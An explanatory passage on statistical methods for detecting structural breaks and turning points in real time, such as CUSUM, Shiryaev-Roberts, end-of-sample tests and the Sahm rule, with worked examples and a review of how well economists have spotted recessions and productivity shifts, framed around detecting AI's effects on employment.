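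A few extreme observations can hide a pattern in much the same way. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) compares professional estimates of current US GDP growth with a naive forecast of zero. On data up to 2019, the professionals were clearly better, with a test statistic of 7.3 against a threshold of about 2. Adding the three pandemic quarters of 2020 increased their relative advantage but reduced the statistic to 1.9, because those quarters greatly raised the estimate of the noise. This test compares forecasts, but tests for a break also divide by an estimate of the noise. US employment data contain the same pandemic shock, so a break test that includes 2020 without special treatment could easily miss a moderate break.

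### Testing the latest observations

Testing the observations that trimming excludes requires a method that works with very little data after the break. Chow's approach can do this, but only if the noise is normal and independent. Both conditions are needed even when the earlier record is long, because a handful of recent errors, say three, is too few to average out.

Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, offers a way around this that works with as little as one new observation. The idea is to use the past to learn how large a forecasting error is normal. For the last m observations, the steps are:

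1. Fit the model to all the data and calculate the errors for the last m observations.
2. Combine them into one number. If the model is just an average, this is the square of their sum, divided by m.
3. Calculate the same number for every earlier run of m observations, leaving part of that run out of the fit each time.
4. Signal a break if no more than 5% of the earlier runs score as high as the latest one.

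With 60 months of data and m = 3, there are 55 earlier runs, so the test signals a break if at most two of them match the latest run. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, and persistent errors do little harm because the earlier runs contain them too. In *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series*, Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2016) used the same method to look for price bubbles in the last 5 or 10 observations of series with 100 or 200. They tested changes instead of levels, which made the method work on random walks, and the false alarm rate stayed nearly the same when they varied the correlation between errors.

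The test still needs a long and stable past. The ECI has 17 record-setting models, so a test on the last three would have only 12 earlier runs of three to compare them with. The latest run would beat all 12 by chance about 8% of the time, so a 5% test is impossible with so few points.

The test also assumes that the size of the noise is stable. If the series becomes more volatile, the test may signal a break even though the trend has not changed, and if the series becomes calmer, the test may miss a real break. The volatility of Canadian productivity growth had fallen by about half since the 1980s, so Van Norden rescaled the data before testing.

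The test also requires knowing when the suspected break began. Van Norden also tried searching for the break over the last 15% of dates, which requires a higher threshold for the same reason as in the sup-F test. Rerunning the test every month creates a separate problem of repeated testing, which the next section covers.

The test's chance of detecting a break depends heavily on the size of the change. Iacone and colleagues simulated two equally good forecasters over 80 periods, then made one of them worse in the last period only. When they doubled the variance of the noise in that forecaster's information, the test detected the change 17% of the time. When they multiplied it by eight, the test detected the change 67% of the time. Van Norden simulated lasting changes in productivity growth, starting from 1.4% a year, and supplied the true date of the change. The test had at least an even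 chance of detecting a tripling of growth within a year, and a doubling after about six quarters. For a 50% rise, the chance was still only about 40% after five years.

The test also cannot show that a change will last, or that the evidence for it will survive later data revisions. In the Canadian figures as first published, van Norden found strong evidence of a break in early 1999. The evidence persisted until a revision of the GDP data in May 2002, then disappeared entirely. The end-of-sample test is probably the best of these methods for an early warning, but a signal from it is only a reason to look more closely at whether the trend has broken.

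### How much data a change of slope needs

A rough formula shows how long a speed-up has to last before anyone could be confident of it. Fit a line to n evenly spaced points over T years, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the slope is s divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their average. For evenly spaced dates, that sum is about nT²/12, so

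standard error ≈ s·√(12/n)/T

Suppose an index of AI capability has noise of s = 2 points, six new models are added each year, and progress speeds up by 7 points a year, close to the ECI's estimated speed-up. Assume also that the break date and the old slope are known exactly. The table shows the standard error of the new slope and the chance that a 5% test detects the change. The last two columns apply if the new line has to start where the old one ended.

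| Time since the break | Standard error | Chance of detection | Standard error, lines joined | Chance of detection, lines joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0 | 14% | 4.0 | 42% |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 70% | 1.4 | over 99% |
| 18 months | 1.5 | over 99% | 0.8 | over 99% |

After six months, the speed-up is smaller than the standard error, so a test would be unlikely to detect it. After a year, it is two and a half times the standard error. These figures are optimistic because a real tester rarely knows the date of the break in advance. If we use Andrews's threshold of 8.68 as a rough guide, the new slope would have to differ from the old one by 2.9 standard errors instead of 2, which reduces the chance of detection after a year from 70% to 32%.

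Collecting data on four times as many models a year would cut the wait only from 12 months to just under 8, because the standard error shrinks with the time the points cover as well as their number. Persistent noise would lengthen the wait, to about 17 months if successive errors had a correlation of 0.5. If the index followed a random walk with steps of 2 points, the slope estimate would take three years to become as precise as it is after one year in the table.

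Requiring the two lines to meet at the break halves the standard error, because the new line can then differ only in slope and not also in level. Software for multiple breaks does not always offer this option. Estima, which makes statistical software, says in its manual that the Bai-Perron procedure cannot fit a slope change in which the two lines meet.

The extra precision depends on the index not having jumped. Suppose the index rises by 3 points once and then continues at its old slope. A line that must start from the old level can only fit the jump by tilting upward. It would show a speed-up of about 9 points a year after six months, and about 4.5 after a year, although the growth rate had not changed. A line that can start at any level would avoid this error but take longer to detect a real speed-up. Anyone who reports a change of slope after a few months should therefore say which kind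 of line they fitted and check whether the estimate shrinks as new models come out.

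## How fast can a break be caught as data arrive, and at what rate of false alarms?

Running a test again whenever a new figure comes out pushes the chance of a false alarm well above that of a single test. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces rates that Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. They apply to normal data with no real effect, tested at the 5% level after every new observation:

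| Tests so far | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The tests here use overlapping data, which keeps the chance lower, but it still rises with each new test and approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a stricter threshold for each test can control the overall false alarm rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten tests at the 1.07% level have a combined false alarm rate of 5%. But monthly jobs figures keep arriving indefinitely, so the number of tests can't be fixed in advance. Engineers usually accept that a false alarm will happen eventually and try to make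 false alarms rare. Since the 1990s, econometricians have often used a threshold that rises over time to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%.

### A running score

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known monitoring method in 1954. It is called the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it produced the running score in the first section's example. It works like this:

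1. Express each new observation as x, its distance from the usual average in standard deviations.
2. Choose d, the size of the shift to look for, also in standard deviations.
3. Add d·x − d²/2 to the score. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Signal a break when the score reaches a threshold.

The amount added is the logarithm of the ratio of how likely the observation would be if the average had shifted by d to how likely it would be if nothing had changed. Without the reset, the score would fall far below zero during a long quiet period and would have to climb back before it could trigger an alarm.

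In this invented series, the average rises by 1 after month 5. With d = 1, each observation adds x − 0.5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

With a threshold of 4, the signal comes in month 12, seven observations after the break. No single month looks very unusual, but the months together do. The last month when the score was zero (here, month 5) is an estimate of the breakpoint. To watch for a fall as well as a rise, an analyst runs a second score with the signs of the observations reversed.

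When nothing has changed, the score in this example reaches 4 about once every 340 observations. Quality control commonly uses a threshold of 5, with one score for rises and one for falls. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, gives this setting an average run length of 465 observations before a false alarm. The statistics software company JMP shows a CUSUM with the same average run length and an average delay of 10.4 observations in detecting a change.

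The main older method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, looks only at the latest observation and usually signals if it is more than three standard deviations from the average. This happens by chance once in 370 observations. For a CUSUM with d = 1, SigmaXL, another software company, finds that a threshold of 4.77 gives the same average run length. Approximate average delays for the two methods, and for a CUSUM with d = 0.25 and the same average run length, are:

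| Actual shift | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, d = 1 | CUSUM, d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 281 | 122 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 35 | 32 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The Shewhart chart is best at catching a sudden collapse. As Xie and colleagues explain, no method with the same false alarm rate is more likely to detect a break in the first observation after it. But the chart uses only the latest observation, so it is bad at detecting small lasting changes. The last two columns suggest setting d on the low side when the size of the shift is unknown, because doing so detects a shift of 0.25 with 47 fewer observations and a shift of 1 with only about four more.

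### The price of fewer false alarms

A simple argument shows how the delay depends on the false alarm rate. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that a CUSUM threshold equal to the natural logarithm of the desired average run length is always high enough. After a break of size d, the score climbs by d²/2 per observation on average. The time it takes to reach the threshold is therefore roughly

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / (d²/2)

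The logarithm of 240 is about 5.5. With one false alarm per 240 months, or 20 years, the formula gives a delay of 11 months for a shift of 1, 44 months for a shift of 0.5, and 175 months for a shift of 0.25.

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. At one per 240 months it is much too pessimistic about small shifts, partly because a lower threshold than 5.5 is enough. This table compares it with a closer approximation, assuming that d matches the real shift:

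| Shift | Formula, one false alarm per 240 months | Closer estimate, one per 240 | Closer estimate, one per 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 44 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| 0.25 | 175 months | 47 months | 109 months |

Suppose monthly job growth usually varies by about 100,000 around its average. A lasting slowdown of 50,000 jobs a month is then a shift of 0.5, or half the usual variation. If the CUSUM were set to give one false alarm every 20 years, it would take 21 months on average to detect the slowdown. By then, employment would be about a million jobs below its earlier trend.

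With an average run length of 240 months, the first false alarm comes after 20 years on average, but the timing is random. The chance of at least one is about 5% in the first year, 22% in the first five years and 50% in the first 14. The CUSUM takes 47 months on average to detect a shift of 0.25, and the chance of a false alarm in that time if there is no break is 18%. A single signal of such a small change is therefore weak evidence unless a break was already fairly likely.

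All these figures assume independent observations. If each month's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, a CUSUM that ignores the correlation will raise false alarms more than ten times as often. Analysts can correct for this by modeling the correlation, but keeping false alarms at one per 240 months then roughly doubles the detection delay.

### How much better could another method do?

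A more sophisticated method would not do much better than the CUSUM on the same series. Gary Lorden set the standard for comparing such methods in 1971, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. Among methods whose average run length is at least some chosen value, the best has the shortest average delay under the worst possible break date and the worst possible data before it. Lorden showed that the CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal.

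The worst case is somewhat pessimistic. Moustakides later showed that it corresponds to an opponent who watches the data and chooses the most damaging moment for the break, which for a CUSUM is when the score is at zero. Breaks in a labor market are not timed this way, so the score will sometimes already be above zero when one occurs, and the CUSUM will then detect the break sooner.

The optimality proof also assumes that the analyst knows the old average, the noise and the size of the shift. If the size is unknown, the analyst can estimate it at each step as the value that best fits the recent data. Lorden found that this adds almost no delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. The method requires storing all past observations, which is easy with monthly statistics.

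The proof also assumes that observations never run out. Han, Tsung and Xian (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Tests for Monitoring Changes in the Distribution*, show that when monitoring has a fixed end, the CUSUM with a constant threshold is no longer optimal, and the threshold has to change as the end approaches. This matters to someone who plans to watch a series for three years, but changing the threshold doesn't make up for the basic shortage of information. A forecaster who wants much faster detection needs less noisy data, more frequent data or a different indicator.

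### Putting a probability on a break

The CUSUM uses only the most likely starting date for the break. The Shiryaev-Roberts method, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, adds up the evidence for every possible starting date. Its score R starts at zero and changes with each observation:

new R = (1 + old R) × L, where L = e^(d·x − d²/2)

The CUSUM adds the logarithm of the ratio L. The threshold is easy to choose because a threshold of 240 guarantees an average run length of at least 240.

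A Bayesian version, which Shiryaev developed, needs one more assumption, the chance r of a break in any given month. Let p be the probability that the break has already happened. Each month, p first rises to q = p + (1 − p)r, because a break may just have occurred. The new observation then changes it to

qL / (qL + 1 − q)

Here are both methods on the series from the CUSUM example, with r = 1%:

| Month | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
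|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev-Roberts score | 2.6 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 41 | 57 | 32 | 108 | 297 |
| Probability of a break | 3% | 8% | 7% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 54% | 76% |

With a threshold of 240, the Shiryaev-Roberts method signals in month 12, as the CUSUM does. This is typical, since the two methods perform almost equally well when false alarms are rare. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports earlier work finding that the CUSUM is faster if the break comes at the start of monitoring, while Shiryaev-Roberts is faster if it comes much later. The threshold usually matters more than which of the two methods is used.

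The Bayesian method gives the probability that a break has happened, which is easier to act on than a score. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the method with r = 1% and a shift of 1. With the alarm set at a probability of 80%, 12% of alarms came before the break, and the average delay was 7 observations. At 99%, false alarms fell to 0.6% and the average delay doubled to 14.

The probability that a trend has broken depends on r, the share of months in which breaks happen. If r is only 0.1%, the same data give a probability of 23% in month 12 instead of 76%. Two forecasters may therefore agree on every number in the series and disagree about whether AI has broken the trend only because they assume different values of r. There is little history from which to estimate r for AI.

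Shiryaev's method is designed to detect one break of known size. Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay helped popularize in 2007, is more flexible. It computes a probability for every possible length of time since the last break and estimates the new average from the data, so it can follow a series through several breaks. It still needs an assumption about the noise, and if that assumption makes extreme values too unlikely, one extreme month can look like a break.

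### Monitoring a relationship

The methods above treat the old average as known. In economics, analysts have to estimate it, and they often want to monitor a relationship, such as how hiring responds to interest rates. In 1996, Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed a way to monitor such relationships. They asked, "is yesterday's model capable of explaining today's data?" (quoted in Bardet and Kengne, 2018, *Monitoring procedure for parameter change in causal time series*).

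The analyst fits a regression to a training period of m observations and uses it to forecast each new observation. If the relationship holds, the forecast errors vary around zero and largely cancel out. After a break, they tend to have the same sign, so their sum moves away from zero. The analyst signals a break when the sum crosses an upper or lower boundary.

In the simplest version of the boundary that Lajos Horváth and colleagues proposed in 2004, its height after k new observations is

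2.24 · s · √m · (1 + k/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, adjusted for any persistence. The number 2.24 makes the chance of ever crossing the boundary about 5% if nothing changes, however long monitoring goes on.

Suppose the training period is 60 months, s is 1, and the model is just an average. The boundary starts at about 17 and rises by 0.29 a month. A shift of 1 adds 1 a month to the sum. If we ignore the noise, the delay depends on when the break comes:

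| Time of break | Delay |
|---|---|
| Start of monitoring | 24 months |
| After 5 years | 49 months |
| After 10 years | 73 months |

A CUSUM with one false alarm per 240 months would detect the same shift in about 8 months if the old average were known. A 5% limit on false alarms over the whole life of the monitoring therefore makes detection much slower.

A shift smaller than 0.29 adds less to the sum each month than the boundary rises, so waiting longer would not help detect it. This is because the old average is estimated from only 60 months of data, with a standard error of 0.13, and new data improve only the estimate of the current average.

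Uncertainty about the training period is also one reason late breaks are hard to catch. If the estimated average is slightly wrong, the same error enters the sum every month. *Asymptotic delay times of sequential tests based on U-statistics* (Kirch and Stoehr, 2020) shows that this error's effect on the delay is negligible for early breaks but not for late ones. The sum also contains all the errors from before the break, which add noise but no signal.

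Gösmann, Kley and Dette (2020), in *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring*, address the second problem by trying every possible break date after the training period. They compare all the data before each date with all the data after it, so old observations no longer dilute the new ones. The observations before the candidate date also improve the estimate of the old average. In their simulations, the method detected more breaks than two standard methods while keeping false alarms under control.

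Outliers are another difficulty. Kirch and Stoehr also study a method that uses only whether each new observation is higher or lower than each one in the training period, so an extremely high value counts no more than a moderately high one. When extreme values are common, this method detects breaks sooner than a comparison of averages, which would help with employment data that include the pandemic.

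### What simulations show

Horváth's full formula multiplies the boundary by (k/(m + k))^η, where the analyst chooses the weight η. A higher η lowers the boundary in the early months relative to later ones, so early breaks are detected faster and late ones more slowly. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, simulated a range of weights, including values higher than earlier work had allowed. They also tested combinations that signal a break as soon as any one of several weighted boundaries is crossed, adjusting the thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%.

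These are their results for 500 training observations, followed by 500 monitoring observations in the no-break case. The early break comes about two observations after monitoring starts, and the late break comes about 500 observations later.

| Weight η | False alarms | Median delay, early break | Median delay, late break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0% | 15 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3.0% | 3 | 84 |
| 1 | 3.3% | 1 | Not detected |
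| Five weights combined | 4.8% | 4 | 28 |

The combination detects an early break nearly as fast as the best single weight, and it also does well for a late one. It is the sensible choice because nobody knows when a break will come. The delays depend on the size of the simulated break, so they don't show how long a real one would take to detect.

The amount of data required is a more serious limitation. Five hundred monthly observations take almost 42 years to collect, and the shortest training period in the simulations, 300 months, takes 25. With 300 observations and seven explanatory variables, the false alarm rate rose to almost 9% for some settings. An AI index with a few dozen models is far too short for these thresholds to be reliable.

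The training period also has to be free of breaks. An analyst can check this with a retrospective method such as the sup-F test, but that test is weakest near the end of the period, just before monitoring begins. A longer training period gives a better estimate of the old relationship but is also more likely to contain a break. For US employment, 25 years of data up to the end of 2022 would include the financial crisis and the pandemic.

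### Watching many series

AI might affect some occupations years before it affects total employment, which is a good reason to watch many series. But watching more series also produces more false alarms. An analyst who watches 50 independent series, each with an average of one false alarm per 240 months, will get a false alarm about every five months.

To restore an overall rate of one false alarm per 240 months, each series needs an average run length of 12,000 months. This raises a CUSUM's detection delay from 8 months to 15 for a shift of 1, from 21 to 51 for a shift of 0.5, and from 47 to 158 for a shift of 0.25. Splitting the data more finely is worthwhile only if the effect, relative to noise, is enough larger in the affected group to offset the longer delay.

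The same problem arises when 50 people each watch one series and only those who see a signal write about it. Each may have used a sound method with a low false alarm rate, but readers would still see a new false alarm every five months. It is hard to find out how many series people are watching without publishing anything.

Real employment series are not independent. Many fall together in a recession, so an analyst may get no alarms for years and then thirty in one quarter. Those thirty alarms are much weaker evidence than thirty independent ones, because one common cause can explain them all.

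Barigozzi and Trapani (2018), in *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models*, assume that a few common forces, such as the business cycle, drive a large set of series, and they monitor how the series move together. If a new common force appears, or the series start to respond differently to the old ones, the original number of forces can no longer account for part of the joint variation. The method can therefore run one test on all the series instead of a separate test on each. In simulations, it raised very few false alarms and detected breaks quickly.

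This kind of test could detect a force pushing many AI-exposed occupations in the same direction, even if the change in each one was small, but it would not identify the force as AI. The test compares data within a moving window. If the series merely start to respond differently to existing forces, the evidence disappears once all the data in the window come from after the break.

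## How well have economists detected turning points in real time?

A turning point is the moment when an economy stops growing and starts to shrink, or the reverse. Most recessions are temporary deviations rather than structural breaks, since output and employment eventually start growing again. But they offer the best record of early detection in economics, because they have happened many times and economists can check the warnings against an official list of dates.

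In the US, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, dates recessions in hindsight. Michaillat (2025), in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, calculates that the committee has taken 6.3 months on average to announce that a recession has begun. The Great Recession began in January 2008, and the committee announced it that December. A warning method is useful only if it can detect a recession before the committee announces it.

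### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm devised the best-known method as a trigger for sending out relief automatically in a recession. FRED's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* applies it to real-time data every month:

1. Average the unemployment rate over the latest three months.
2. Find the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. A result of 0.5 percentage points or more signals that a recession has started.

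The averaging filters out noise but delays the signal. If unemployment has been flat and starts to climb by 0.2 percentage points a month, the rule signals a recession in the fourth month. At 0.1 points a month, it does so in the sixth.

Sahm reports in *The Sahm Rule and expertise on recessions* that the rule had been triggered in every US recession since the 1970s and never outside one. Michaillat puts its average delay at 2.7 months and its longest delay at 7 months. However, the rule is unreliable on data from before 1960.

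The rule also works less well abroad. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) tested it in 32 countries, using the threshold that gave the best results in each. The rule caught about two-thirds of recessions early. But 37% of its 154 signals were false, even though the OECD counted a signal as correct if there was a recession within 12 months before or after it. Because the thresholds were fitted to the same data used to test the rule, the results on new data would probably be worse.

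### The false alarm of 2024

In 2024, the rule gave a false alarm in the US too. The indicator rose from 0.37 in May to 0.43 in June, Fortune (2024) reported. In July, the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13%, against a low of 3.60%, according to DataSetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. The difference of 0.53 percentage points triggered the rule.

No recession followed. The yield curve, which compares long-term and short-term interest rates, had also signaled a recession in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) lists both the rule and the yield curve among the signals that proved wrong. In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0%, slightly below the average that had triggered the rule.

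Sahm had doubted the signal before it came. In late July 2024, Fortune reported that she did not think a recession was imminent, because consumer spending and payrolls did not look like those of a weakening economy. In a column that Metals Mine reposted as *Why might this time be different?*, she explained that workers were returning after the pandemic somewhat faster than employers were creating jobs.

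Suppose 960 of the 1,000 people in a labor force have jobs and 40 are looking for work. Ten more people start looking, and four of them find jobs. Employment has grown, but 46 people out of 1,010 are now unemployed. The unemployment rate has risen from 4% to 4.55%, enough to trigger the rule if the increase lasts.

Immigration can have the same effect. Brookings' *Making sense of labor market indicators amid data imperfections* describes research that explains the period through changes in both labor supply and demand.

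Supply can't be the whole explanation, because demand for workers also weakened. Michaillat notes that the number of vacancies per job seeker fell from 2 to 1 between 2022 and 2024, and that industrial production shrank during parts of the slowdown. Rules that require vacancies to fall as well as unemployment to rise also signaled a recession. However, demand fell from such a high level that the economy only returned to normal. The Sahm rule had detected a real change but misclassified it as a recession.

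### Two million perfect rules

Michaillat's method uses vacancies as well as unemployment. In a recession, unemployment rises and vacancies fall, so a rule that requires both changes can use lower thresholds without reacting to noise in either series.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, used monthly US data going back to April 1929. Michaillat smoothed and combined the two series in 69,212 ways and tried up to 10,000 thresholds for each, which gave almost 700 million possible rules, or classifiers. Of these, 2,343,752 were "perfect", meaning they detected all 15 recessions between 1929 and 2021 with no false alarms.

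To choose among them, Michaillat calculated the delay between the start of each recession and each classifier's signal. The average delay shows how early a classifier is, and the standard deviation of the delays shows how precise it is. A graph of one against the other has an edge, or frontier, made up of the classifiers that no other classifier beats on both. There were 210 of these, and seven had a standard deviation below three months:

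| Classifier | Average delay | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the seven | 1.5 months | 2.2 months | 2 months early to 5 late |
| Slowest of the seven | 3.2 months | 1.8 months | 1 to 7 months late |

One "perfect" classifier, at the far end of the frontier, gave its signals an average of 273 months early, or almost 23 years. It counted as perfect because it gave 15 signals and the method paired signals with recessions in order, the first with the first and so on.

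With this many candidates, about 21,000 rules would have got all 15 recessions right by chance if each rule had a 50% chance of handling each recession correctly. The same approach produced 1,844,564 perfect classifiers in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) and 137,457 in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026).

A better test is to choose a rule using data up to a certain date and then try it on later recessions. Michaillat did this in an October 2026 revision, which also requires the warnings to come at the right time. The table shows the number of months after the start of each recession:

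| Start of recession | First warning | Full certainty | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The method has a good record. Its estimate of the probability that the US was in the Great Recession reached 100% in August 2008, the month the economist Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that there was no chance the US was in a recession. But its first warnings can be weak, because any probability above zero counts as a warning. In February 1980, the probability was only 7%. Six successes is also a small sample, since a method that catches only 61% of recessions has a 5% chance of catching six in a row. And although the rules were chosen without knowledge of later recessions, Michaillat knew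 about all of them when designing the list of candidate rules.

Like the Sahm rule, the method falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–24 slowdown. Its estimated probability of recession rose above zero in October 2023 and reached 100% in July 2024. One false alarm in 48 years is a long average run length, but it occurred in the most recent test and came from the same classifier that had detected the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020.

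Michaillat also compared 34 methods of choosing among the perfect classifiers. The seven that favored the earliest warnings on past data performed worst on new data, mostly because of the 2023–24 slowdown. During that slowdown, the earliest classifier assigned recession probabilities equivalent to 23 months of certain recession. The best method was to choose the classifier that became certain soonest.

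After the slowdown, Michaillat retrained the method with the slowdown labeled as a non-recession. The new classifier gives a recession probability of 0% for every month since December 2020, including May 2025, for which the first version of the paper gave 71%. The new classifier's indicator peaked at 0.47 points in the slowdown, only 0.06 points below the level it would reach in a recession that just met the upper threshold of 0.53. Retraining made the method fit one more past case, but there is little reason to expect it to classify the next unusual case correctly.

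A recession may also have started even though a rule has not triggered. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* points out that people usually set the thresholds high enough to avoid any false alarms in past data. The indicator is therefore still below its threshold in the early months of a real recession.

### Slow changes in trend

Economists have taken much longer to detect lasting changes in trends. US productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. Kahn and Rich write in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) that the slowdown "went unrecognized for many years". They describe a widely held view that policymakers overestimated how much the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, which contributed to the high inflation of the 1970s.

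The delay is unsurprising because productivity data are noisy. Quarterly productivity growth, expressed as an annual rate, has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. If quarters were independent, and an economist knew the old trend and the date of the break, a test at the 5% significance level would need about 7 years of new data to have a 50% chance of detecting a 1.5-point fall in trend growth, and 14 years to have an 80% chance.

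At the next break, productivity growth rose, returning to about 3% a year from 1996. But in 2000 the economist Robert Gordon still attributed about half of the improvement to the business cycle. In his 2001 paper, Hansen found some evidence of the revival in monthly figures for makers of durable goods. According to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, these figures ran to April 2001, so he had about five years of data from after the break.

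Kahn and Rich tried to detect the revival sooner by adding other series. In standard growth theory, productivity, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked all follow the same long-run trend, while much of their noise is separate. They assumed that this trend is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth state, and estimated the probability of each from the figures as published each August. The probability of high growth barely changed with the 1997 figures but rose distinctly with the 1998 figures. By 1999, the estimates were almost the same as those made with data up to 2006.

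This is the best evidence that using theory to choose extra indicators can speed up detection. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because Kahn and Rich's estimate of the delay changed from version to version. It was two years in a January 2003 draft of *Tracking the New Economy*, one quarter in an October 2003 draft, and about six quarters in the published version (2007). Each estimate measures the delay from a break date that the model itself estimated in hindsight.

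The model did less well on the next break. In mid-2005, its estimates began to show productivity growth returning to the low state. Statisticians then revised pay growth upward, which removed the signal, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. Later data show that the signal had been right, with US business productivity growth falling from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–2015.

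Economists took about fifteen years to find a third break, the fall in the volatility of US economic growth around 1984. The standard deviation of annual GDP growth was 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s and 1.5 in the 1990s. McConnell and Perez-Quiros (1998), in *Output fluctuations in the United States*, were among the first to identify the change as a structural break, and they traced it to steadier production of durable goods. The paper appeared in a journal in 2000.

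Noise can't explain most of this delay. The fall in the standard deviation from 2.7 to 1.5 points cut the variance by about two-thirds. The rough formula for the CUSUM's delay, adapted to a change in variance, gives about five years if we accept one false alarm every 20 years. Someone monitoring volatility could therefore have detected the break around 1989. Economists were probably slow mainly because they were watching the economy's growth rate rather than its volatility.

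### Why the newest trend estimate is the worst

Economists judge whether the economy is running too hot or too cold by estimating the output gap, the difference between actual output and its trend. In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2002) compared estimates of the US gap based on data available at the time to later estimates for the same dates. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. An economist who estimated a gap of 2% could easily find later that it had been zero or 4%. The errors also persisted, so waiting a quarter or two did not fix them.

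Revised data were only a minor cause. The main one was that an estimate of the trend in the middle of a series uses data from both sides, while an estimate at the end has data from only one. Suppose that the trend is the average of five periods, centered on the current one, and output has been:

104, 106, 108

To estimate the trend for the third period, an economist needs the next two values. The natural guess is that growth will continue, to 110 and 112, which makes the average 108 and the gap zero. If output instead stays at 108 for two periods, the average is 106.8 and the gap is 1.2. If output falls to 106 and 104, the gap is 2.4. In both cases the estimated gap changes even though the original three numbers have not been revised.

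The method goes wrong because it relies on the old trend continuing, which is uncertain at a turning point. An earlier version of the paper, *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that real-time estimates tend to be severely biased around turning points. Any claim that employment is currently above or below its trend has the same problem, unless the trend comes only from data before the suspected break.

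### A bad sign from a falling unemployment rate

Some indicators mislead even when the data are accurate. In November 2026, the median time unemployed Americans had been looking for work rose to 12.2 weeks, a five-year high, and the share who had been looking for at least 27 weeks rose to 28.0%, the highest since December 2021. Someone watching for job losses from AI might take this as evidence that displaced workers could no longer find new jobs.

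Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that these figures resulted from an improvement. Over the previous year, the number of people unemployed for 14 weeks or less had fallen, while the number unemployed for longer had barely changed. If seven people have been looking for work for 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 40 weeks, the median is 10 weeks. If the first two find jobs, the median for the other five is 14 weeks, although nobody is worse off.

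The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show why short-term unemployment fell: people might have found jobs, or fewer might have started looking. For November alone, Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs note that attributes the fall in the unemployment rate to 22,000 more people in work and 178,000 fewer in the labor force. The duration figures aren't evidence that long-term unemployment was getting worse, since the number of long-term unemployed was flat. Counting the long-term unemployed directly would have avoided the false signal.

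Berger found another false signal in the same report. Each January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months, which can create an artificial level shift in the data. The published figures show the labor force shrinking by one million in a year, but an experimental series that corrects for this shows it growing by 337,000. A break test on the published series could flag the January adjustment as a change in the job market.

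### A turn with no earlier cases

Economists can base recession rules on the 15 US recessions since 1929, but an AI-driven fall in employment has no agreed precedent. Researchers can still estimate how often a proposed warning rule gives false alarms by running it on decades of data from before modern AI. But they can't measure how often it would detect a real AI-driven fall, or how quickly. They can only simulate falls of different shapes and sizes, and the results depend on which ones they choose.

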